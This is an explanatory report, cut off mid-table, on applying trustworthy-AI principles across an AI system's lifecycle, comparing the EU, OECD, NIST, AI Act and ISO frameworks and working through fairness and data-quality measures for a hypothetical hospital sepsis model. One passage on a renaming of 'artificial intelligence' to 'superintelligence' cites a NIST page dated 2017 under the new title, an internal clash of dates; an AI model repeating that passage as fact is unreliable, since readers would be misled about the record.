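# Applying trustworthy-AI principles at each stage of the AI lifecycle, and the security risks they miss

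## What are trustworthy-AI principles, and what stages does an AI system go through?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that meets a stated list of principles, such as fairness, transparency and robustness. A principle, such as "AI should be fair", states a broad value without a test for whether a system respects it. A requirement restates the principle for one system in a form that people can check. For example, a hospital might require that a diagnostic model miss no larger a share of cases among women than among men. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written dozens of lists of principles, most of them after 2016. Some authors use "responsible AI" or "ethical AI" to mean much the same thing.

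### Three lists of principles

Three lists from public bodies have become common points of reference. The oldest is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and the group presented the final text in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The group called the list's seven entries requirements, but none has a pass mark, so they are principles in the sense above.

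The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states, followed a month later with five principles. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024). The OECD revised the recommendation in May 2024, largely in response to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. One addition calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

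The newest list comes from a US federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary, and the agency is now revising it. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven "characteristics" of trustworthy systems. Unlike the EU's later AI Act, none of the three lists is binding law.

The table groups entries by subject, so a broad entry can appear in more than one row. It shortens the title of the OECD's second principle, on the rule of law; the full title also includes fairness and privacy.

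| Subject | EU expert group (2019) | OECD (2019, updated 2024) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against attack | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient |
| Safe and dependable performance | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; Safe |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | No separate entry |
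| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; Explainable and interpretable |
| Answerability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
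| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate entry |

These lists classify security differently. The European list includes it under "technical robustness and safety", alongside accuracy, reliability and fall-back plans. The OECD names security in a heading, but the text beneath it covers "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" without mentioning any particular attack. Only NIST separates security from safety and accuracy, and its chapter mentions data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and the theft of models or training data.

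Frameworks use the word "robust" differently. NIST files robustness under "valid and reliable" and defines it as the ability to keep up performance "under a variety of circumstances". An organisation that tests its model on blurry images and unusual patients could fairly call it robust in that sense without testing it against any attacks. The European heading groups robustness with resilience against attackers. The academic synthesis *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) instead pairs security with privacy and robustness with accuracy.

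### How far the lists agree

In the best-known count of such documents, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded the text of 84 sets of principles or guidelines and identified eleven overarching principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

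The documents agree less than the counts suggest, because the counts measure how often a word or its near-synonyms appear. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differ on what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to put it into practice. Transparency, the most common principle, could mean publishing source code, explaining how a company uses data, admitting a system's limitations, or disclosing investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to ask for audits, while technical fixes came mostly from the private sector. The researchers did not count security as a separate principle. They included it under non-maleficence, together with safety, precaution and harm in general, so the figure of 60 cannot show how many documents addressed attacks.

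Later work is similarly loose. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) bases a survey of practitioners on four of the five common principles, and calls non-maleficence "security". It drops responsibility on the grounds that it lacks an accepted definition and occurs infrequently. The second reason is odd, because Jobin and colleagues found responsibility exactly as often as non-maleficence.

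The documents also offer little guidance on what to do when principles conflict. One remedy for bias is to gather larger and more diverse datasets, but this conflicts with giving people more control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should take priority in such a case, how to resolve the conflict, and who should enforce the result. NIST acknowledges a similar limit in its own list, since analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to settle it depends on the values in the setting.

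### Training a model and using it

A hospital might use an AI system to get earlier warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A developer builds a model from the records of past patients, some of whom developed sepsis, and the hospital connects the model to its live patient records. When a patient's risk score passes a threshold, the system alerts a nurse.

The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds in one past patient's measurements (pulse, temperature, blood counts), compares the resulting score with what happened to that patient, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to that outcome. After many thousands of these corrections, the numbers encode a pattern linking measurements to outcomes. An error in the records, such as a ward logging its sepsis cases under another name, becomes an error in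 the model's behaviour. An engineer cannot fix it by correcting a line of code, because nobody wrote the pattern down as a rule.

The developer then tests the model on patients whose records it kept out of training. A common measure of accuracy is the proportion of test cases that the model labels correctly (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020, *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The choice of measure matters because a useless model can score well on this one. If 5 patients in 100 develop sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is right 95 per cent of the time.

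The use stage, which engineers call inference, is simpler. The system takes in new measurements and produces a score, and in most systems the adjustable numbers don't change after training. Some systems keep learning from the data they receive during use, and Toreini and colleagues note that training, testing and use overlap in these systems.

### From nine workflow stages to five

Training is a small part of building an AI system. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into nine stages. The researchers took the stages from a workflow already in common use at Microsoft, rather than deriving them from their study, and organised their questions around them. They interviewed 14 Microsoft engineers, most of them senior, then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's mailing lists on AI and received 551 replies. Because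 the workflow came from Microsoft, the stages reflect how one large software company worked in the late 2010s, but they resemble older schemes from data science, which is some reason to think they hold more widely.

In the first stage, *model requirements*, designers decide which features machine learning can feasibly provide and what type of model suits the problem. In *data collection*, the team finds existing datasets or gathers its own. *Data cleaning* removes inaccurate or noisy records, and *data labelling* attaches the correct answer to each remaining one. For the hospital, labelling means establishing which past patients actually had sepsis and the hour it began. In *feature engineering*, the team selects informative signals from the raw data, such as the change in a patient's pulse over six hours instead of single readings. After *model training* comes *model evaluation*, in which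 the team tests the model against measures fixed beforehand and, in critical fields, adds extensive human review. *Model deployment* installs the finished model where it will run, and *model monitoring* checks for errors in real use.

The scheme from Amershi and colleagues lacks a stage at each end. It starts with choosing a model, by which point someone must already have asked whether a model is worth having. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) puts that question in a first stage called value proposition, which covers what problem the system should solve and whether AI improves on present practice. The scheme also has no stage for switching a system off, whereas the OECD includes retirement in its definition of the lifecycle. Five broader stages can cover all of this.

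| Stage | Workflow stages of Amershi and colleagues | Added at the edges | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Model requirements | Whether to use AI at all | Deployer and developer together |
| Data | Data collection, cleaning, labelling | | Developer, often with the deployer's records |
| Training and evaluation | Feature engineering, model training, model evaluation | | Developer, with separate testers |
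| Release | Model deployment | Trial runs and fitting the system into existing work | Deployer, with the developer's instructions |
| Monitoring | Model monitoring | Updates and retirement | Deployer, with the developer for repairs |

Some boundaries between stages are a matter of convention. For instance, Toreini and colleagues count feature engineering as work on data. This report groups it with training because, as Amershi and colleagues point out, the two happen in one step in many modern models.

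### Why the stages loop back

AI teams rarely go through the stages in a straight line. In the Microsoft workflow, a team can return to any earlier stage after evaluation or monitoring. Building a model is largely experimental, so engineers try a model, a setting or a version of the dataset, look at the result, and try another. Teams also repeat stages because real-world conditions change after the training data is collected. Amershi and colleagues describe engineers who notice a large gap between training data and real data, collect more representative examples and run the workflow again.

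Such change over time is usually called drift, whether it occurs in the data a system receives or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, the model starts scoring patients unlike any in its training records. If the laboratory changes its blood test, the same number no longer means the same thing. A successful sepsis model can also distort the data later used to retrain it. When a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment prevents sepsis, the new record pairs alarming measurements with a healthy outcome. Retraining on many such records will teach the model to ignore the signs it should catch.

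Because an AI system can return to earlier stages of its lifecycle, a check against the principles applies only to the version of the model tested, at the time of the test. A fairness test run before release is weak evidence about a model that the developer retrained eight months later.

### Who acts

Most of the responsibility falls to the developer, who builds a model or system, and the deployer, who puts it to use. In the example these are a software company and a hospital, though a hospital with its own data scientists could be both. When they are separate, each has information the other lacks, so neither can diagnose drift well alone. The company knows what was in the training data, while the hospital learns which patients fell ill after the model had scored them as safe.

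Kim and colleagues divide the roles within those organisations further. They distinguish leaders, who set goals and policy; designers, who turn a business need into a technical problem; developers in the narrow sense; deployers; and end-users, such as the nurse. They also include the people the system affects, here the patients. One person can hold several of these roles. When Kim and colleagues examined a system for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, three of the seven people they interviewed were designer, developer and deployer at once.

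That kind of overlap weakens any check, since people end up judging their own work. NIST's *Audience* (2023), another chapter of the same framework, recommends as best practice that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify it. Auditors are more separate still, because they examine the system from outside the team. But outsiders may not get access to critical data, and the insiders who have it also have a conflict of interest. Audits mostly take place after a system is in use and look at its results, so Kim and colleagues argue for what they call assurance, in which outsiders review both how the team worked and what it produced at several points in the lifecycle.

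### Why map principles to stages

The lists of principles do not follow these divisions. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines held developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry", among others, responsible.

To bring its seven requirements closer to practice, the European High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* in July 2020, a checklist that turns them into questions an organisation answers about its own system. The group had tested an earlier version through fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. It advises that a mixed team complete the list, including developers, lawyers, procurement staff and front-line users, and it lets organisations pick the questions that suit them or add their own. The security questions include whether the team considered data poisoning and whether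 it "red-teamed" the system, meaning it deliberately attacked the system to find weaknesses.

Those questions describe tasks, unlike the principle of "technical robustness". But a team can answer yes to the question on red-teaming after spending one afternoon attacking an early prototype, because the question doesn't specify when the attack should take place, who should carry it out, or what result would be bad enough to delay release. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

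A principle doesn't specify a task, a date or a responsible person. Mapping it to the stages of a lifecycle is one way to add all three. For fairness in the sepsis model, the map might require that, before training begins, the developer's data lead compare how often the records mislabel sepsis in each patient group, correct the labels where the rates differ, and file the comparison where the hospital and an auditor can find it.

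## How do the main frameworks tie principles to stages?

The main frameworks link principles to lifecycle stages in three ways. Some researchers draw a grid of principles against stages and fill each cell with tasks. NIST describes four kinds of work that an organisation repeats throughout a system's life. The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to events such as the first sale of a system. International standards and an OECD report combine parts of these approaches.

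### Grids of principles and stages

*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) organises a large body of technical research as a grid, following eight principles through data preparation, algorithm design, development and deployment, and management, which includes monitoring and audits. The team worked at the Chinese online retailer JD.com and wrote mainly for people who build AI products. The principles include familiar ones such as fairness and privacy, as well as reproducibility and generalisation, which is a model's ability to make accurate predictions about data it has not seen. The sequence starts with data preparation, so it has no stage for deciding whether to use AI at all.

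Each principle needs work at several stages. Robustness, which Li and colleagues define broadly enough to cover deliberate attack, requires a team to clean the training data, choose algorithms that tolerate altered inputs, monitor the live system for anomalies and audit its risks. They argue that a failure at any one of these points can undermine the whole system.

A grid is useful because its empty cells are easy to see. Suppose the company behind the sepsis model removes patients' names from its training data, but the live system writes full patient records to an unprotected log. The privacy row would have an entry under data but none under deployment.

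Grids can also mislead by making each cell look like a separate task. Li and colleagues warn that improving each principle separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system. Protecting privacy can limit how fully a system's outputs can be explained, and pursuing fairness can reduce accuracy for some groups. Even robustness and generalisation can conflict, since training a model on inputs altered to fool it may lower its accuracy on ordinary test data.

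A later grid, made for health care, covers four of the European expert group's seven requirements: privacy and data governance, fairness, transparency, and technical robustness. Its cells contain statistical methods with example code. For fairness, the developer compares patient groups in the data and can add artificial records for the smaller ones, then give those groups more weight during training. After deployment, another method handles uncertain predictions about disadvantaged groups more cautiously.

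The code for the health-care grid was run on two public datasets, one with about 102,000 hospital visits by diabetic patients and the other with 1,190 heart-disease records. Those trials show that the methods work on more than one dataset, but no hospital used the resulting models. Human oversight, accountability and societal well-being were left for future work because they lack direct technical solutions. This is a serious gap for hospitals, where nurses and managers do much of the oversight.

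### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), divides AI risk management into four functions. In *Govern*, an organisation sets organisation-wide policies, roles and training. In *Map*, it establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. In *Measure*, it tests and tracks those risks, and in *Manage*, it decides what to do about them. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each briefly describing a result the organisation should achieve.

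NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then start with Map, but it allows any order and wants them to repeat the cycle, so the functions do not correspond to lifecycle stages. When the hospital opens its cancer ward, for example, it would map the new patients' risks, measure the sepsis model's errors on them, and decide whether to retrain the model or switch off its alerts on that ward.

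Fairness appears in all four functions. Under Govern 1.2, the organisation builds the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness, into its policies. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs its decisions about risk. Under Map 1.2, people of varied backgrounds and expertise describe the setting, and under Map 5.1, the team estimates how likely and how serious each identified impact is. In the sepsis project, a nurse might point out that one ward records symptoms less fully for patients who speak little English. The team would then estimate how many missed cases this could cause.

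Measure 2.11, the only subcategory that mentions fairness by name, covers evaluating fairness and bias "as identified in the map function" and documenting the results. Measure 3.3 adds a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and Measure 4.3 uses consultation and field data to identify improvements or declines. The organisation decides under Manage 1.1 whether development or release should go ahead. After release, Manage 4.1 covers monitoring, appeals and overrides, and Manage 4.3 covers telling affected communities about errors.

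The fairness test therefore depends on the mapping. If the team never identifies bias as a risk, Measure 2.11, read literally, gives the testers nothing to evaluate. Measure 1.1 offers some protection because it calls on the organisation to document any characteristic it will not or cannot measure. But organisations may choose which subcategories to apply, so a company could skip both. Measure 2.11 also does not specify who runs the test, when, or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

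NIST acknowledges in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management needs. It also leaves to future work any evaluation of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

### The revision of NIST's framework

Version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, is still current in December 2026, although NIST's website lists a revision as in progress. NIST had originally expected to hold a formal review by 2028. But in July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

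That instruction affects some of the subcategories on fairness more than others. Govern 3 covers "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity, but Measure 2.11 uses none of these terms. A revision could therefore keep the fairness test in Measure 2.11 while changing the guidance on who helps decide what to test for.

NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to particular technologies and sectors. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions, according to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares NIST's framework with the AI Act and an international standard.

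*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for NIST dated 7 April 2026, proposed another profile, for critical infrastructure. Operators would use it to tell developers and suppliers what they require, in a form that those parties can act on. The profile would stress the need for "adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages". By contrast, Measure 2.7, the security subcategory in version 1.0, is not tied to a stage. In one of the note's examples, developers have hardened a plant-monitoring system against hostile inputs, and staff watch for conditions outside its tested range.

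The concept note is a short plan with no subcategories or tests of its own. NIST has invited infrastructure operators and suppliers to help develop the profile. By early December 2026, it appeared to have published neither a draft of the profile nor a revised framework.

Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's main page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

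### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. It bans a few uses and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Most duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for the developer that puts a system on the market under its own name.

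| Article | What the provider must do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, test for and reduce risks | All stages, with testing before release |
| 10 | Manage the quality of data and examine it for bias | Data; training and evaluation |
| 11 | Write technical documentation | Before release, with updates afterwards |
| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Design, for use during monitoring |
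| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Release |
| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Design, for use after release |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | All stages |
| 17 | Run a quality management system with written procedures | All stages |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Monitoring, under a plan written before release |

A provider may not lawfully sell a high-risk system until it has passed a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider carries out the check itself, while many products under Annex I need an outside body to do it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

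No provider has to meet the high-risk duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. A sepsis model sold as a medical device would probably fall under Annex I. For AI in machinery, the regulation moves the requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules, which the Commission must amend to include them.

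Other parts of the Act already apply. Its original bans took effect in February 2025. Two new bans, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Omnibus kept the 2 August 2026 start date for most transparency duties.

The Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary. This matters for fairness at the data stage because, without such a basis, a developer may be unable to check whether a model misses more cases in one ethnic group. The check requires knowing each patient's ethnicity.

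Separate duties have applied to general-purpose models, which developers train for many uses, since August 2025. These duties apply to the model itself, however a deployer later uses it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a larger enforcement role.

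### International standards and the OECD's report

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation plans its policies and controls, carries them out, checks the results and corrects any problems. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation, typically for three years with an audit each year.

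The certificate covers the organisation's processes. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves it to laws, contracts and circumstances to determine which risks are unacceptable. A hospital that buys the sepsis model from a certified company knows that the company has a procedure for assessing effects on patients, but the certificate alone does not show how many cases the model misses.

ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, deals with stages more directly. It adapts existing software and systems engineering standards to AI and describes the processes that make up a system's lifecycle. For AI, it adds processes such as data engineering and continuous validation, which is repeated checking that a model in use still performs as it should. A company could use ISO/IEC 5338 to decide what work each stage needs, and ISO/IEC 42001 to assign responsibility for that work and check that it is done.

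The OECD's *Advancing Accountability in AI* (2023) sets out four steps for managing risk through the lifecycle: define the context and criteria, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. These steps correspond closely to NIST's Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. The report also relates risks to lifecycle stages and surveys tools for dealing with them. It is an overview of existing practice, and organisations cannot be certified against it.

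### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Does it name the stage? | The responsible party? | The evidence? | The pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Broad groups, such as engineers and regulators | Tests and metrics, but no required record | No |
| Health-care grid | Yes | Developers in general | A checklist and code | No |
| NIST | Sometimes, as in "post-deployment" monitoring | Left to the organisation | Documentation, usually without a set form | No; the organisation sets its own risk tolerance |
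| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, often through legal events such as sale | Yes: provider, deployer, importer or distributor | Yes: technical documentation, logs and a monitoring plan | Rarely as a number; the provider sets thresholds before testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly, through its lifecycle controls | The organisation, which must assign roles | Documents that auditors can inspect | For the management system only |
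| ISO/IEC 5338 | Yes | Left to the organisation | Expected outcomes of each process | No |
| OECD report (2023) | Yes | Discusses the roles of different parties | Suggests tools and documentation | No |

The AI Act is the most specific of the frameworks about responsibility and evidence, but none of them sets a numerical threshold for deciding whether the sepsis model is fair enough to release.

The frameworks in the table are similar but not interchangeable. Consultants and researchers often publish "crosswalks", tables that match clauses in one framework with clauses in another. Dhiman argues that these hide differences in legal force, in what each framework governs and in how it defines risk. Under the AI Act, a system's risk level depends largely on whether its purpose appears on a list, whereas NIST asks the organisation to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in context. The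 same test report might support both, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace the Act's conformity assessment. Dhiman proposes a single set of controls and evidence for all three frameworks, but this is a conceptual design that has not had a field trial.

### Should frameworks set pass marks?

NIST deliberately sets no pass marks. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends on the setting, and it calls for human judgement in choosing both metrics and thresholds. Ideas of fairness vary between cultures and applications. Metrics can also be too simple, and organisations can game them. NIST notes that a system's predictions can be roughly balanced across demographic groups even though people with disabilities cannot use it.

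The sepsis model shows another difficulty with a universal threshold. Suppose the model misses 8 of 40 women with sepsis (20 per cent) and 9 of 60 men (15 per cent). A rule that fails any model with a gap of five percentage points or more would reject it. But with so few patients, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about half the time even if the model worked equally well for both sexes. The same percentages among 4,000 women and 6,000 men would be strong evidence of a real difference.

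The right score for triggering an alert also depends on the ward. Lowering it catches more cases but causes more false alarms, which an intensive care unit with plenty of nurses can handle better than a crowded general ward.

The argument against leaving pass marks open is that almost any result can then count as compliance. A developer could run the fairness test, find that the model misses twice as many cases among women as among men, document the finding and release the model anyway. That would satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11. Map 1.5 asks the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, but because the organisation can carry out the functions in any order, the developer could choose the limit after seeing the result. Dhiman reports a similar criticism of the AI Act, that it relies too much on correct procedure and too little on continuing assessment of the actual risk.

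There is a strong case for letting hospitals set different limits, since their needs may differ, but no hospital needs to choose its limit after seeing the result. Article 9 of the AI Act lets the provider choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but requires the provider to define them before testing.

A provider could still choose a lenient threshold. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the Act. These could narrow the choice for some kinds of system, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. A deployer can also negotiate its own terms. Before the sepsis model is tested, the hospital could write into its contract the largest acceptable gap in missed cases between women and men, and the number of patients of each sex that the test must include.

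## What do the principles require while a system is designed and built?

To make a principle checkable, a team has to restate it as a requirement, choose a measure, set a threshold, keep an evidence record of the result and name the person responsible for it. In the sepsis project, fairness might become the requirement that the model catch sepsis about equally well in every patient group. The measure would be the share of true cases that trigger an alert, and the threshold would be a gap of at most five percentage points between groups. The evidence record would be a dated test report, and the company's head of testing would be responsible for it.

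Few published frameworks go that far. *POLARIS* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 138 frameworks examined, 55.2 per cent supported only gathering requirements and 5.7 per cent covered every phase of software development. The EU expert group's assessment list, for example, consists of questions without thresholds.

In *Towards a structured AI development lifecycle for reusable AI products*, Celepija, Lepri and Kazhamiakin (2025) split the building and running of AI for public bodies into 15 operations and specify the inputs and outputs of each. For example, model evaluation produces a report. A separate operation, model validation, compares that report with thresholds in a settings file and returns true or false, and a false result can block deployment. So far they have tried the framework only in a proof of concept. *AI Application Operations* (2026) adds clear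 ownership of each document, role and stage.

The table applies the chain to the sepsis model, with invented thresholds.

| Stage | Requirement | Measure and threshold | Evidence record | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The system gives earlier warning than staff do now | Median warning gained: at least two hours | Signed decision to build | Hospital's medical director |
| Data | Labels are accurate for every patient group | Share of labels that match a clinician's review: at least 95% in each group | Review results, filed with the dataset | Company's data lead |
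| Training and evaluation | The model catches sepsis about equally well in every group | Share of cases caught: gap of at most five points | Test report naming the model version | Company's head of testing |
| Training and evaluation | The model reveals little about any one patient | Privacy parameter epsilon: at most 3 | Privacy calculation, filed with the model | Company's privacy officer |

### Design: whether to build, and which errors cost most

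Before choosing a model, the hospital has to decide whether an AI system is worth having. For sepsis, the evidence of benefit is thin. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that researchers have reported thousands of sepsis models, but relatively few studies have shown any effect on patients. They tested Epic's widely used commercial model, and knew of one study suggesting it had a benefit. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent. But its researchers identified cases from billing codes, and staff newly alert to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the recorded death rate even if no more patients survived. A hospital in this position should compare the model with other ways to spend the money, such as faster laboratory tests,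 and write down in advance what finding would stop the project.

The statement of intended use needs to be narrow enough to test. Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic sepsis model at nine US hospitals for almost six months in 2024, covering 198,494 hospital visits, and hid its scores from clinicians. When they compared a case of sepsis within the next eight hours with a non-case, the model gave the case the higher score 90 per cent of the time in emergency departments, 82 per cent on wards and 76 per cent in intensive care. "Detects sepsis in hospital patients" would cover all three settings, whereas "Alerts nurses on general wards to adults who may develop sepsis within eight hours" specifies which patients to test the model on and how far ahead it must predict.

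The statement should also specify what people do with the output. Kowald and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who can intervene in individual decisions, from one "on the loop", who mainly monitors the system. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if a nurse must examine the patient before treatment starts, but it leads to unnecessary drugs if the system orders antibiotics itself.

Listing the affected groups at this point shows whether the planned test can cover them. In the US study, race was unknown for 13.9 per cent of visits, so no test by race could include those patients. The group "multiracial or other" had 36 sepsis cases under the definition used to train the model. If a model caught about 82 per cent of them, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points either way, too wide to check a five-point limit. The hospital can gather more records or state that it has no evidence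 for that group.

Someone must also weigh a missed case against a false alarm. If the model's score is a true probability, the alert threshold that minimises total cost follows from a short formula:

alert when probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

A hospital that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm should send an alert when the patient's risk is above 5 per cent. If it considers a missed case nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. To use this formula with the Epic model, the developer would first have to convert its raw scores into probabilities, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk. The ratio is a judgement about patients' lives and nurses' time, which the hospital is better placed to make than the software company.

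### Data: permission, provenance and labels

Hospitals collect records to treat people, and a patient who agreed to treatment has not necessarily agreed to let their records be used to train a commercial product. Depending on the country and the purpose, the new use may be permitted by consent or in other ways. The ethics board overseeing the US study waived informed consent because the research posed minimal risk. In such a case, the evidence record would include the board's approval and its conditions. It should also state whether the company may reuse the data for another product, and what happens if a patient objects.

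Provenance covers where each record came from, which software extracted it and what anyone changed afterwards. If a developer discovers that one ward logged sepsis under the wrong name, good provenance lets them find the affected records, correct them and retrain the model. It also helps when someone has tampered with the data.

Labels need as much care as the measurements. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832 cases with the first, 3,881 with the second and 2,366 with the third. The model's developers had trained it on the first definition. At a balanced alert threshold, 11.4 per cent of its alerts were correct by that definition, 5.9 per cent by the second and 6.8 per cent by the third. A contract that promises a level of accuracy must therefore name the definition used to measure it.

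The first definition, known as Sepsis-3, also depends on what staff did, since hospital software identifies suspected infection from orders for cultures or antibiotics. A patient nobody suspected of infection may never be recorded as a case. If staff are slower to suspect infection in patients who speak little English, the records will undercount sepsis in that group, and a model tested against those labels could look accurate while missing the same cases. To find the problem, clinicians would have to review a sample of charts from each group, including patients with no sepsis label.

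Developers often record such facts in a Data Card, a short structured document on a dataset's origin, collection, labelling, gaps and suitable uses. Celepija and colleagues give it as an example of what a team can document while preparing data. For the sepsis model, the card should give the definition of sepsis, the dates and wards covered, the number of cases in each group, and the results of the chart review.

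### ETSI's data-quality metrics

Organisations and sectors differ in how they judge whether data is good enough, according to the *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute. ETSI, a European standards body, tries to offer a shared method in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a non-binding technical report that defines 18 metrics, most of them with formulas. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that the working group also built an open-source tool that scores a dataset against these metrics.

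ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. One contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Metric | Calculation | Census result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Values present ÷ values expected | 99.1% | Occupation is missing from 5.6% of records |
| Label quality | Correct labels ÷ labels checked | 100% | ETSI checked 153 records, all of people with large capital gains |
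| Coverage | Categories present ÷ categories expected | 100% | One person in each racial category would be enough |
| Anonymity | Risk = 1 ÷ size of the smallest group sharing the same identifying details | 100% risk | How many people are this exposed |
| Representation bias | Women's rate of high income ÷ men's rate | 0.36 | Whether the gap reflects real incomes or faulty records |

ETSI treats a ratio below 0.8 on the last metric as possible evidence of bias. Despite its name, the metric does not measure how well the data represents women, who make up only a third of the records. The cut-off would also be unsuitable for sepsis. In the US study, 2.4 per cent of women's visits and 3.6 per cent of men's involved sepsis, a ratio of 0.67, but this may be because men had more sepsis.

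The other dataset has 20,631 rows of engine readings from a NASA simulation. It scored 100 per cent for completeness but 75 per cent for traceability, because its documentation left some units unclear. ETSI acknowledges that a perfect score for integrity is typical of simulated data. It measured timeliness using network delays it had invented. The two trials show that people can calculate the metrics on datasets of this size, but ETSI did not test whether data with better scores produces better models.

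The scores would be more useful to the hospital if they were broken down by patient group, because a dataset can be 99 per cent complete overall and still lack most blood results from one small clinic.

### Measuring fairness

A fairness test for an alert system derives three measures from four counts in each group: true cases that triggered an alert, true cases missed, false alarms, and healthy patients who triggered no alert.

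- **Recall** = cases caught ÷ all true cases
- **False-positive rate** = false alarms ÷ all patients without the condition
- **Precision** = cases caught ÷ all alerts

Suppose the sepsis model has the same recall and false-positive rate in two groups of 1,000 patients, but sepsis is twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 50 |
| Cases caught | 90 | 45 |
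| Cases missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 95 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
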